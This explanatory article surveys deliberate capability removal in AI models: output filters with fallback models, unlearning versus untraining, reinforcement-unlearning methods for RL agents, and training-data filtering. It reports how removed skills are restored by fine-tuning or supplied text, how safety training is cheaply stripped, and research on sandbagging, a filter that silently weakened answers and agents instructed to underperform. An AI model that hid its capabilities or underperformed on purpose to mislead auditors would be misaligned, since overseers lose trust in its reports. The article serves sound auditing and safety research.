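# Removing capabilities from deployed AI models on purpose: methods, misuse and auditing

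## What it means to make a deployed model fail on purpose

Capability removal means changing an AI model, or the software around it, so that it can no longer do a chosen kind of task. The tasks that should fail are the target tasks, and those whose performance must not change are the retained tasks. For example, a company might want a programming assistant that can repair security holes but can't write exploits, which are programs that use such holes to break into computers. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model in two forms that differ in roughly this way. Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, writes exploits very well. Claude Fable 5 is open to anyone and runs on the same trained network, but with filters that block requests for exploits.

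### Models, agents and the people around them

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly those units affect one another. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on enormous collections of data and gives the model broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, or with rewards for good answers, and takes far less computing. This difference in computing matters here because fine-tuning is a common way both to remove a capability and to restore it.

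An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does next based on what it observes. In a program that plays a video game, the policy may be one small neural network. In a coding agent, it comes from the language model's weights and the instructions and tools the model is given.

Most users have no access to a model's weights. The company serves the model, meaning it runs the model on its own machines and lets others send requests through a web page or a programming interface (an API). Some developers instead publish the weights, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that anyone who downloads such a model can modify it without restriction.

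Five parties matter. The owner controls the weights and decides what to remove. The deployer builds a product on the model and offers it to users. Anthropic is both owner and deployer for its own chat application, while a software firm that builds on the API is only a deployer. The user sends requests. The attacker tries to recover the missing capability, or plants a failure in somebody else's model, for instance through a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present). The auditor is an outsider who checks the owner's account. Auditors and attackers face much the same technical problem, elicitation, which means getting the best performance the model can give. Their methods depend on their access. With black-box access they can only send queries, while with white-box access they can inspect and change the weights.

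### Why an owner would want a model to fail

Owners most readily cite misuse as their reason for making a model fail on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and another on work that could speed up frontier AI development, such as designing the systems that train large models. The company said it was worried that it might accelerate other developers who lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, so the filter serves both safety and commercial motives, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that the first version of the AI development filter weakened answers without notifying the user.

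Other reasons are legal. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering models trained on those data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that lawyers still dispute this reading. Copyright holders make similar demands. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites newspapers' lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which a court later overturned.

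These reasons lead to different requirements. Someone who wants personal data erased cares whether the data shaped the weights, so filtering the output may not satisfy them. Someone worried about exploit code cares only whether anyone can still get the model to write it, not which documents taught the skill. An owner who wants to avoid speeding up rivals may be content to give them last year's performance, which they could have had anyway.

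### Four states that look alike

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for an exploit for a known browser bug and doesn't get a working one. The model may never have learned the skill, or the owner may have erased it. The skill may also remain in the weights without showing in normal behaviour, which makes it a suppressed capability. Or the model may have the skill and no tendency to refuse, but a filter outside it blocks the exchange. These cases can look identical to the user, but they lead to different results if the filter fails or the weights leak.

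If the agent never learned to write exploits because the owner kept such material out of the training data, a filter has little to protect. A thief gets an agent that programs well but lacks this skill, and must find the data and train the skill in himself. Leaving out the data doesn't guarantee that the agent can't write exploits, though. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model may reassemble a missing skill from the harmless pieces that remain, and Bogen and colleagues describe the related problem of a user who supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. An agent that understands memory management may get quite far toward writing an exploit if the prompt includes a tutorial.

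Erasure should leave the owner in the same position, if the skill is really gone. Researchers disagree about when a skill counts as gone. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased when no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay fixed, and accepts that light fine-tuning may still bring some of it back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) is stricter. It reserves "true forgetting" for removal that holds even against an attacker with white-box access, which it calls an open challenge. The looser standard may be enough for a model that stays on the owner's servers, but it is of little use once the weights leak, because a thief can then fine-tune the model.

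Suppression is weaker still, because an agent that has learned to refuse exploit requests can still write exploits. A cleverly worded request may therefore succeed even on the owner's own servers. An attacker who has the weights needs little ingenuity. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers cheaply removed safety training from models, in one case for under $200 of computing.

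The outside filter is the clearest case because Anthropic measured it. The company gave its models known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to build an attack that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere, with some of the browser's usual defences absent. With the filters off, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, succeeded in 8.8%. Fable 5 hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8, an arrangement known as fallback, so users who make those requests get roughly the 8.8% success rate. A request the filter misses reaches the model that scored 88.4%. Anyone who steals the weights also gets that model, without the filter, which is a separate program. In its discussion of biology, Anthropic conceded that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of reaching the unprotected model, for example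 by theft.

Asking the model questions will not distinguish these cases. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) argues that a test based only on answers will count a refusal as successful removal, even if the knowledge can still be recovered from the network's internal activity.

### The task stated formally

Let w₀ stand for the original system and w for the changed one. Let T be the score on target tasks and R the score on retained tasks. The owner chooses a level L for the target tasks and a tolerance ε for the others, and wants

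T(w) ≈ L  and  R(w) ≥ R(w₀) − ε.

For methods that retrain the model, Xu and colleagues give the usual recipe. The training procedure searches for weights that make a weighted sum small:

a · Forget(w) + b · Retain(w) + c · Distance(w, w₀).

The Forget term shrinks as the model loses the target knowledge. The Retain term is the ordinary error on data the model should still handle, and the optional Distance term penalises large departures from the original model. The numbers a, b and c set the relative weights of the three terms. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the Forget term is the ordinary training error on the target examples with its sign reversed, so training increases that error.

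Making that sum small does not prove much, and the same survey sets out a separate test for success. What remains of the target must fall below one threshold, usefulness on retained tasks must stay above another, and changes to behaviour outside the target must stay below a third threshold. The last two requirements overlap but catch different faults. For example, an agent might keep its average programming score while getting worse at fixing memory errors and better at building web pages. The tester must set all three thresholds before judging success. The model must then meet them along every route to the target, under every kind of access and at every later time that the claim covers; the claim is unsupported if any of these tests is missing.

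For the coding agent, the routes would include a plain request, a request disguised as routine debugging, and notes the agent saved from earlier sessions. Later times would include the day after the next fine-tuning run. Access makes the largest difference to T. On the Firefox test, T for Fable 5 is close to 8.8% for a user whose requests the filter catches, and 88.4% for someone who has the weights. A single value of T is therefore incomplete without the type of access it applies to.

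### How badly should it fail?

The formula does not specify L. A natural choice is the score of a model that never saw the target material, because the owner would then undo only what the model learned from that material. That score is usually above zero. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained on everything in a benchmark except the part to be forgotten. A considerable share of its answers still contained the excluded knowledge, apparently because the remaining examples resembled the excluded ones. A coding agent trained without exploit material would presumably still find some simple exploits, since it can read code and reason about crashes.

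This level is hard to measure because retraining a frontier model from scratch costs too much to do for a comparison. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, suggest stand-ins, such as a smaller retrained model or the last version saved before the disputed data was added. *The Geometry of Ignorance* avoids the problem by testing models on invented people and things that nobody had written about, so no model could have learned about them, and comparing the results with those for Harry Potter, which most models have learned well.

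An earlier model's level is much easier to work with, because the owner has already measured and released that model. Anthropic used this kind of baseline when it concluded that Fable 5 gave no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. But the earlier model can still do harm. Opus 4.8 often gained control of a processor register, a large step towards an exploit, though it rarely completed the exploit. The level can also change over time, because the company's policy was to fall back to its most recent Opus model, and a better Opus would give every user a more capable fallback.

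An owner can also aim for outright failure, where the model refuses or produces useless output, which looks like the cautious choice for exploit code. Some methods cause this failure by breaking the model. *Leak@k* (2025) tested a model after one popular unlearning method and found no leak of hazardous knowledge, because the model answered in gibberish. The paper calls this over-forgetting, and a benchmark that rewards low scores would rank that model first.

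Scoring below chance takes more knowledge than scoring at chance, so a model that does worse than an untrained one must know something about the task. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing gets about 25% right by guessing. To score 5%, a test-taker has to recognise the right answers and avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this reasoning from the tests psychologists use to detect feigned impairment. Similarly, an agent whose exploits always break at the one line that matters must be good at identifying that line.

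This kind of failure also tips off an attacker. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) notes that a model made to answer wrongly has only learned a wrong label, and that its errors leak information about what the owner tried to hide. However, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which small models were told to underperform, and none of the 12 test conditions produced scores significantly below chance. So although a score far below chance is good evidence of hidden knowledge, a model that scores at chance may still be hiding knowledge.

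### Unlearning and untraining

The phrase "never saw the data" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that the literature had conflated. Both start from a forget set, the training examples that the owner gives to the removal procedure. Untraining aims for the model that would have resulted from training without the forget set. Unlearning aims for the model that would have resulted from training without any examples of the behaviour that the forget set illustrates, including those the owner never found.

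Suppose the owner of the coding agent finds 500 exploit write-ups in its training data but misses another 19,500. Even if the owner untrains the 500 perfectly, the model has still been trained on the other 19,500 and will write exploits about as well as before. To remove the whole skill, unlearning would have to generalise from the 500, much as ordinary learning generalises from examples. If the owner had found every write-up, untraining them and unlearning the skill would have the same result.

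This affects both methods and tests. Triantafillou and colleagues point to experiments on corrupted training data in which untraining methods failed badly when given only part of the corrupted set. They also warn against a standard privacy check, the membership inference attack, which is used to guess whether a given example was in the training data. A model can pass that check for all 500 write-ups and still have the skill.

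Their definition covers only behaviour that would disappear if a definite body of training data were absent. It excludes general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, that arise from many different sorts of example. Exploit writing seems to fall in between. Part of it comes from documents about exploits and part from ordinary debugging, and there is no obvious rule for where to divide them. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted pictures may leave pictures of people in Halloween costumes, while deleting everything related to spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue destroys far more than intended.

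Yoon and colleagues use the term the other way round, reserving "machine unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified dataset, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They would describe the rest as suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal. They worry that a boundary like "no exploit code" is a policy decision, and that researchers use a term that implies a strict guarantee while testing only whether the model withholds the information. In their example, a company trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning without permission. If the model refuses the original questions but remains better at mathematics, the data still affect its performance.

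Safety researchers mostly use "unlearning" in the broad sense, to mean further training meant to erase specific knowledge or skill from a trained model. That usage is probably too settled to change. The two papers agree on the more useful point that anyone claiming to have unlearned something should name the model they are trying to match.

### Is this just alignment?

Alignment is the effort to make a model follow people's intentions and values, and developers usually treat blocking dangerous abilities as part of it. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that capability control should be a separate goal. Alignment depends on context, they say, because an answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. They conclude that some abilities, such as giving detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal,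 need limits that apply in every context. They add that owners who see the problem as alignment will concentrate on the last stages of training and neglect the training data and the software around the finished model.

They also conjecture that most of the performance loss people blame on alignment comes from capability control. Their evidence is thin. They cite models that refuse harmless requests, but acknowledge that current training mixes the two goals so thoroughly that the source of the loss is hard to isolate.

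One objection to separate limits is that a fully aligned model would not need them, because it would decline harmful requests by itself. One reply is that attackers manipulate the context-sensitive judgement such a model would rely on. This does not fully answer the objection, since a perfectly aligned model would presumably recognise the manipulation. The case for separate limits is stronger for existing models, and stronger still when the weights leak, because a thief can fine-tune good judgement away.

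Dual use is the harder problem, because a security engineer often needs a working exploit to show that a vulnerability is real. For this kind of reason, Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to partners who defend important software. The same code is then allowed for some users and forbidden for others, so the limit depends on context after all. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it. Their idea of an absolute prohibition fits pathogen enhancement much better than exploit code. In both cases, capability control still differs from alignment in its test, which is the most that anyone can get out of a model rather than what the model does when people ask.

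Critics also say that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse for anyone to remove one hazardous skill without damaging general reasoning. Supporters of removal reply that even imperfect removal makes attacks harder, and that most attackers have limited resources. That seems right for ordinary misuse through an API, but it is less reassuring when weights are stolen, since anyone able to steal a frontier model can probably also afford to fine-tune it.

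## Making a reinforcement learning agent fail in one chosen environment

Removing one skill from a large language model is hard partly because nobody can say exactly where the skill begins and ends. The problem is easier to define for small agents that learn by trial and error. Their owner can list the environments they trained in, choose one, and count how many steps the agent needs there before and after the change. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reinforcement Unlearning*. They define forgetting an environment as performing badly in it, and they train an agent to fail there while it keeps working everywhere else.

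Ye and colleagues wanted to protect privacy. An agent trained to navigate from street photographs may have learned the locations of restricted sites, whose owners could demand that it forget them. They define forgetting by analogy with people, who take longer to find things in a place they have forgotten than in one they know. They acknowledge that this differs from the usual aim of unlearning, which is to match a model retrained without the data.

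### Environments, rewards and Q-values

An environment consists of states, actions, a transition function that determines which state follows each action, and a reward function that scores each move. In the paper's simplest test, a grid world, the agent moves up, down, left or right towards a destination and has to avoid obstacles. All the environments have the same states and actions, but their transitions differ because the obstacles are in different places.

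The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows its policy:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the state, a is the action and r₀ is the reward for the first move. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent is a small neural network that receives the state and outputs one Q-value per action. Ordinary training nudges each Q-value towards the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

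### A loss with two terms

Let π be the trained policy, π′ the policy after unlearning and S_u the states of the target environment. Ye and colleagues minimise

L = E[s in S_u] ‖Q_π′(s)‖∞ + E[s not in S_u] ‖Q_π′(s) − Q_π(s)‖∞

The first term is the largest Q-value in each state, averaged over states in the target environment. The second is the largest change in any Q-value in each state, averaged over states in the retained environments. Training therefore shrinks the Q-values in the target environment and holds them fixed in the retained ones. The two terms are the Forget and Retain terms of the general recipe, weighted equally.

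Because the environments share their states, the network can tell the target apart only if its input contains something distinctive about that environment. Where a corridor in the target looks just like a corridor elsewhere, the two terms of the formula conflict: the first pushes the corridor's Q-values down, and the second pulls them back toward their original values.

The other difficulty is that double bars normally mean the largest absolute value, but the paper's list of notation defines them as the maximum entry. This matters when rewards are negative, as they are in the grid world. Suppose the Q-values in some state are −10, −12, −30 and −40. Minimising the largest absolute value raises the −40 towards zero, which makes the worst action look better. Minimising the maximum entry instead lowers the −10, with no lower limit.

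### Decremental training

Ye and colleagues call their first method decremental reinforcement learning. The agent first explores the target environment for a fixed number of steps, choosing its actions uniformly at random. It records each step as a sample containing the state, action, reward and next state. The actions have to be random because a trained agent would head straight for the destination and collect too few samples.

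The owner then fine-tunes the network on these samples with the two-part loss. The second term uses a sample of states drawn evenly from the retained environments, because checking every state in them would take too long.

This method can also damage the agent's performance in other environments, which is called over-unlearning. One cause is similarity between environments. Another is that the new policy is identical to the old one at the start of fine-tuning, so the second term is zero and only the first has any effect. The second term begins to counteract damage only after some has occurred. *Data Duplication* (2025) describes an attack that exploits similarity, in which someone requests the removal of an environment that resembles a victim's.

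Ye and colleagues advise against reversing the sign of the rewards in the target environment, though it might seem simpler. They expect it to disrupt what the agent learned about rewards in general, and so to harm its performance in every environment.

### Retraining in an altered copy

The second method, environment poisoning, changes the environment the agent trains in but not its training rule. The owner copies the target environment and alters the copy so that actions have false results. For example, when the agent moves right into an open square, the copy returns a different state, as if an obstacle stood there.

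A second learning algorithm chooses the alterations. In each round it picks a change to the transition function, usually the one that has worked best so far and occasionally a random one. The agent learns a new policy in the altered copy. The second algorithm then receives its own reward:

λ₁ · (change in the agent's policy in the target) + λ₂ · (reward the agent earns elsewhere)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ determine the relative weight of the two parts. The algorithm updates its strategy, alters the copy again, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds.

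That reward is for changing the policy, not for performing badly in the target, so an agent that switched to an equally good route would also earn it. The agent fails in the real environment because it has adapted to a false one. In the experiments, the false state could normally differ from the true one in three of the eight numbers that describe it. Allowing more of them to differ lowered performance in the target further.

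### What happened in the tests

The main experiments used three kinds of environment: the grid world, a simulated household, and a three-dimensional maze in which the agent collects keys. The networks were tiny by current standards. The grid-world agent had two hidden layers with 64 and 32 units.

In the grid world, decremental training raised the average number of steps in the target environment from 19.34 to 55.8 and lowered the total reward from −44 to −273.5. Steps and rewards barely changed in most of the retained environments, but performance shifted noticeably in environments 18 and 19. Poisoning had a similar effect on the target and left those two almost unchanged. Both methods showed the same pattern in the household and the maze.

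Both methods were also fast. Removing one environment out of twenty took 18.8 seconds with decremental training and 20.2 seconds with poisoning, compared with 198.6 seconds for retraining from scratch. In their conference slides, Ye and colleagues describe poisoning as the more expensive and more effective method, though it took only 1.4 seconds longer in this test.

The comparison is less clear-cut for a film recommender, where each user counts as an environment and the owner wants the agent to serve one user badly.

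| | Target user: accuracy | Target user: reward | Other users: accuracy | Other users: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 92.07% | 41.42 | 91.52% | 39.9 |
| Decremental training | 68.63% | 20.03 | 90.89% | 38.82 |
| Poisoning | 64.41% | 18.25 | 91.43% | 37.17 |

Poisoning hurt the target user more than decremental training did. It also preserved the other users' accuracy better, but it reduced their reward by about 7%, compared with about 3% for decremental training. So the claim that poisoning spares the retained environments depends on whether accuracy or reward is measured. Ye and colleagues interpret the target user's results as a shift towards random recommendations, but an accuracy of 64% or 69% suggests that the agent still predicts something about this user, perhaps from tastes that many users share. The network makes a yes-or-no choice about each film, so random guesses would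 be right about half the time if the two answers were equally common.

In the last test, a simulated aircraft landing, each method tripled collisions with obstacles. The loss does not limit how the agent fails, so the same training that makes an agent take a longer path through a maze makes a vehicle crash more often.

### Low Q-values do not guarantee failure

Suppose the Q-values for up, right, down and left at some junction are (1.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1), and fine-tuning divides them by ten, to (0.1, 0.08, 0.02, 0.01). The first term of the loss has fallen by 90%, but a greedy agent still goes up. If fine-tuning does this at every junction, the agent reaches the destination in the same number of steps as before.

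The loss as written acts on the network's Q-values, which forecast reward, but it contains no actual rewards. Training can therefore lower the Q-values without changing what the agent earns. Low Q-values show that the agent earns little only if the forecast is accurate.

The first term depends only on the largest action value, so in a simple lookup table, training would lower the 1.0 until it dropped below 0.8, and the agent would then go right. With more training, all four values would become about equal and the choice would be arbitrary. In a neural network, the four outputs share most of their weights, so lowering one tends to lower the others, and the actions may keep their order.

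The way the agent turns Q-values into actions also matters. Some agents choose at random but favour high values, for instance with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/0.1). Such an agent would go up 88% of the time before the scaling and 37% afterwards, so shrinking the values does cause it to make mistakes. It is not entirely clear which kind of agent the paper tested. Its main algorithm, the Deep Q-Network, normally picks the action with the highest Q-value, but an appendix describes the network's output as a probability for each action.

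The agents changed their choices as well as lowering their forecasts, since an agent with unchanged choices could not have needed almost three times as many steps. The average reward per step also fell, from about −2.3 to −4.9, so the agent was making worse moves as well as more of them. These findings apply to particular trained agents, and the loss does not guarantee the same result in others. An owner who used it would have to measure the agent's behaviour, because the loss can be low even when the agent does not fail at all.

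Ye and colleagues have one measure that directly addresses the order of actions, the truth ratio. It divides the average probability of a wrong move by the probability of the right one, the move that brings the agent closer to its goal. They then test whether the unlearned agent's pattern of ratios differs from a retrained agent's, and treat a high p-value, which means the test found no clear difference, as a sign of strong forgetting. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two agents are alike. The comparison also seems at odds with their finding that an agent retrained without the target environment performs well in it.

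### The agent that never saw the environment

For anyone who wants to remove a capability, the most important result in the paper by Ye and colleagues is that an agent retrained from scratch without one environment could still navigate it almost as well as the original agent. The retrained agent had learned general rules, such as avoiding obstacles and taking short routes, that also worked in a grid it had never seen.

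Their slides illustrate forgetting with an agent that acts at random because it has "never seen this environment". The retraining experiment contradicts this. In these experiments, making an agent match one that never saw the target does not make it fail there, which takes deliberate training. They made the same point with another baseline, which retrained the agent on all the environments but reversed the loss for samples from the target. That agent did fail in the target, but the baseline used about ten times the computing resources of their own methods.

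The paper's definition is therefore right for an owner who wants the agent to fail, but "forgetting" is a misleading name for it. The paper also doesn't establish that the skill is gone. It notes that further training could restore the agent's performance in an environment, but doesn't measure how long that would take. Fast relearning would suggest that the skill had been suppressed rather than removed.

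### What environment inference can show

Ye and colleagues introduce environment inference to test whether the removal worked. An outsider watches the agent act in the target environment and tries to work out the layout. For example, if the agent always steps around a certain square, that square probably holds an obstacle. The outsider knows the states, actions and rewards, but not the transition function.

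The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with random transition functions and scores each by how well it would explain the agent's behaviour. It then combines parts of the best ones, makes small random changes, and repeats. In a grid of 5 by 5 squares, the best guess matched the true layout in 13 of the 25 squares before unlearning and in 5 after decremental training.

This shows that the agent's behaviour reveals less about the layout to this method, not that the network stores less about it. The agent retrained without the target environment has no memory of it but still moves sensibly there, so an observer could presumably infer the layout from that agent's behaviour too. Environment inference seems to measure how purposefully the agent acts, which largely repeats what the step counts show. The attack is also weak, and Ye and colleagues describe it as a check on their methods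 rather than a measure of what an adversary could achieve.

### Does the failure reveal the target?

An agent that fails in one environment and succeeds everywhere else draws attention to that environment. The failure is more conspicuous if the agent generalises well, as the paper's agents did. After being trained in 20 grid worlds and having environments removed, they still performed well in 5 new ones. An observer who sees an agent cope with unfamiliar grids but fail in one particular grid can reasonably conclude that somebody trained it to fail there, since unfamiliarity would not explain the failure.

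Ye and colleagues also consider whether an adversary who knows the agent is minimising its reward could use this to reconstruct the environment. They argue that decremental training leaves some randomness in the agent's choices, and that poisoning scrambles the transitions it learned. This may protect the environment's layout, but it does not hide which environment the owner removed. They report no experiment against an adversary who knows about the removal.

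How much this leak matters depends on why the capability was removed. If a recommender suddenly serves one user badly, observers can infer that the user probably asked for deletion, which defeats part of the purpose. A company that has announced a limit loses nothing when people notice it. An owner who wants to hide the target could make the agent worse in several other environments as decoys, but that would reduce the performance that both methods are meant to preserve.

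### Later work on forgetting in reinforcement learning

Later researchers disagreed over the definition. *TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) adopted it and applied it to single trajectories, each the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run. Its agents learn offline, from a fixed set of records, as a hospital might train an agent without experimenting on patients. Ye and colleagues suggest that their own methods would also work on stored data, but *UBA-ORL* (2026) classes them as online only. *TrajDeleter* first lowers Q-values on the trajectories to be forgotten and raises them on the rest, then fine-tunes the agent to restore its original rewards on the remaining data. In the authors' own audit, it removed 94.8% of the targeted trajectories in about 1.5% of the time that retraining takes. The agents' rewards stayed within about 2% of those of retrained agents, so forgetting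 a few runs did not make them fail at the task.

Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Selective Amnesia*, object to methods that alter rewards or transitions, because these change the environment when the aim is to change the policy. They remove a single observation, such as the agent's position in a corridor, and measure success by how often the agent chooses the same actions as one retrained without that observation. Agreement was 100% in two very small tests and averaged about 86% in a third, where the agent had to avoid a cliff. By this standard, an agent that performs badly in the target has not unlearned it, because the retrained agent performs well there.

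Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, set a still stricter requirement. After a deletion, the learner's output must be statistically indistinguishable from what it would have been if a harmless dummy had taken the deleted user's place from the start. They prove that this is possible for problems small enough to store in a table. The expected computation is a fraction ρ√(ln T) of that needed for retraining, where T is the number of episodes and the designer chooses ρ. A smaller ρ reduces the computation, but the bound on the reward lost during learning contains a term that grows as 1/ρ. This is a much better privacy guarantee than anything in *Reinforcement Unlearning*, but it does not guarantee that the agent will fail in any environment.

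### Does any of this cover language-model agents?

The most direct successor to this work is *Secure Forgetting* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author and applies the idea of unlearning an environment to agents built on language models. It assumes that the agent's owner cannot change the model's weights. Instead, the owner deletes the agent's notes about the target environment, and a small helper model writes an instruction for the agent to perform badly there. Despite its name, *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses a different problem. It uses reinforcement learning to make a language model forget data.

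In a grid world, this instruction to underperform raised the number of steps taken in the target environment from about 21 to between 57 and 61 for agents based on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. Performance in other environments hardly changed. These results resemble the earlier ones, but here the agent is following an instruction, and anyone who can remove it can restore the original agent. Instructions can also affect tasks they weren't meant to affect. When told to forget heating tasks in a simulated household, the GPT-based agent avoided putting things in the microwave even when the task involved no heating.

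*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) removes information that an agent receives during a session. It rebuilds the state that an identical agent would have reached without seeing the information, and recomputes only the steps after the information arrived. This removes the information's effect on the session but does not change the skills stored in the weights.

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, do change the weights, but for nearly the opposite purpose. They want an agent to drop a particular sequence of actions and still complete the task some other way. Their own method largely managed this. The evidence on deliberate failure comes from a method they included for comparison, negative preference optimisation, which researchers developed for unlearning in language models. They applied it to a model with 3 billion parameters that performs household tasks:

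| Target tasks | Success on targets, before and after | Success on other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 91.5% → 1.2% | 87.3% → 85.6% |
| Heating | 91.1% → 1.9% | 87.6% → 85.0% |
| Cooling | 83.7% → 2.4% | 88.8% → 88.0% |
| 100 tasks of mixed types | 82.0% → 75.1% | 88.2% → 77.0% |

Shi and Wang count the first three rows as a catastrophic loss of usefulness. Under the definition in *Reinforcement Unlearning*, these results are close to ideal, since the agent fails at one kind of task and keeps nearly all its ability at the others. In the last row, however, performance fell more on the other tasks than on the targets. The mixed set was much smaller than the other sets, which may explain part of the difference, but the more likely reason is that cleaning tasks, unlike a random assortment, have something in common that training can act on.

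## Keeping a capability out during training

The agents in those experiments had already learned the tasks that their owners wanted them to fail. An owner who trains a model from the start can instead use data filtering, which means removing material about the target tasks from the training data. But in the grid worlds, an agent could navigate an environment it had never seen, because general rules it had learned elsewhere still applied. Filtering works only where general skill can't replace what the owner left out. It looks best suited to specific facts, since a model can't work out by reasoning alone which mutations let a flu virus spread through the air. Exploit writing looks harder to filter out, because so much of it is ordinary programming.

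### Selecting what to leave out

Training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents or more, so an owner needs a first test that uses little computing and can save a better one for the documents it flags. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for biology related to biological weapons. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a text search flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. The search flagged about 8.4% of documents in the main training phase. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, could then review the flagged documents and readmit the harmless ones. This review used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model.

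The larger drawback of filtering is that it also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 98% recall and 44% precision for the classifier, so it catches nearly all the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier's review and dropped everything the keyword search flagged, which was 8–9% of the data. When they did use the classifier, in the last phase of training, it readmitted nearly half of the flagged documents. The University of Oxford's press summary, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, is therefore too generous when it describes the 8–9% as only the relevant material.

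Filtering training data by token, the word or word fragment that a model reads, discards less useful text than filtering by document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that picked up basic French from stray quotations in English web pages. A document filter would either miss those quotations or remove a lot of good English with them. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous, while keeping biology. They used a classifier to label each token, then either ignored the model's errors on medical tokens during training or went further and replaced those tokens with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed biology less than filtering documents did.

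The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters (weights), the model trained with medical tokens replaced predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

### Why a skill that was never learned is harder to restore

An attacker has to teach the missing skill to a model trained on filtered data, but only has to undo a shallow change in a model fine-tuned to hide the skill. Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods for removing biology knowledge, using small models trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to match an unfiltered model, while models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million.

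*Deep Ignorance* is the largest public test of this idea. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, each on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that scored each answer separately instead of listing the options. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

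They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

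The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which many people could afford. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, since the public dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, but they say nobody knows how much effort an effective dataset would take. Stephen Casper, a co-author, made a stronger claim in the press summary, that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the models resisted this amount of training on this material.

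### What filtering leaves open

The clearest gap in filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

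An agent that can search the web can find the material that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little in such cases, because the person could have run the same search. That is reasonable for a fact, but less convincing for a skill like exploit writing, where the agent also applies what it finds. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could benefit from the same weakness by training one filtered model and connecting it to a database of hazardous knowledge only for users it trusts.

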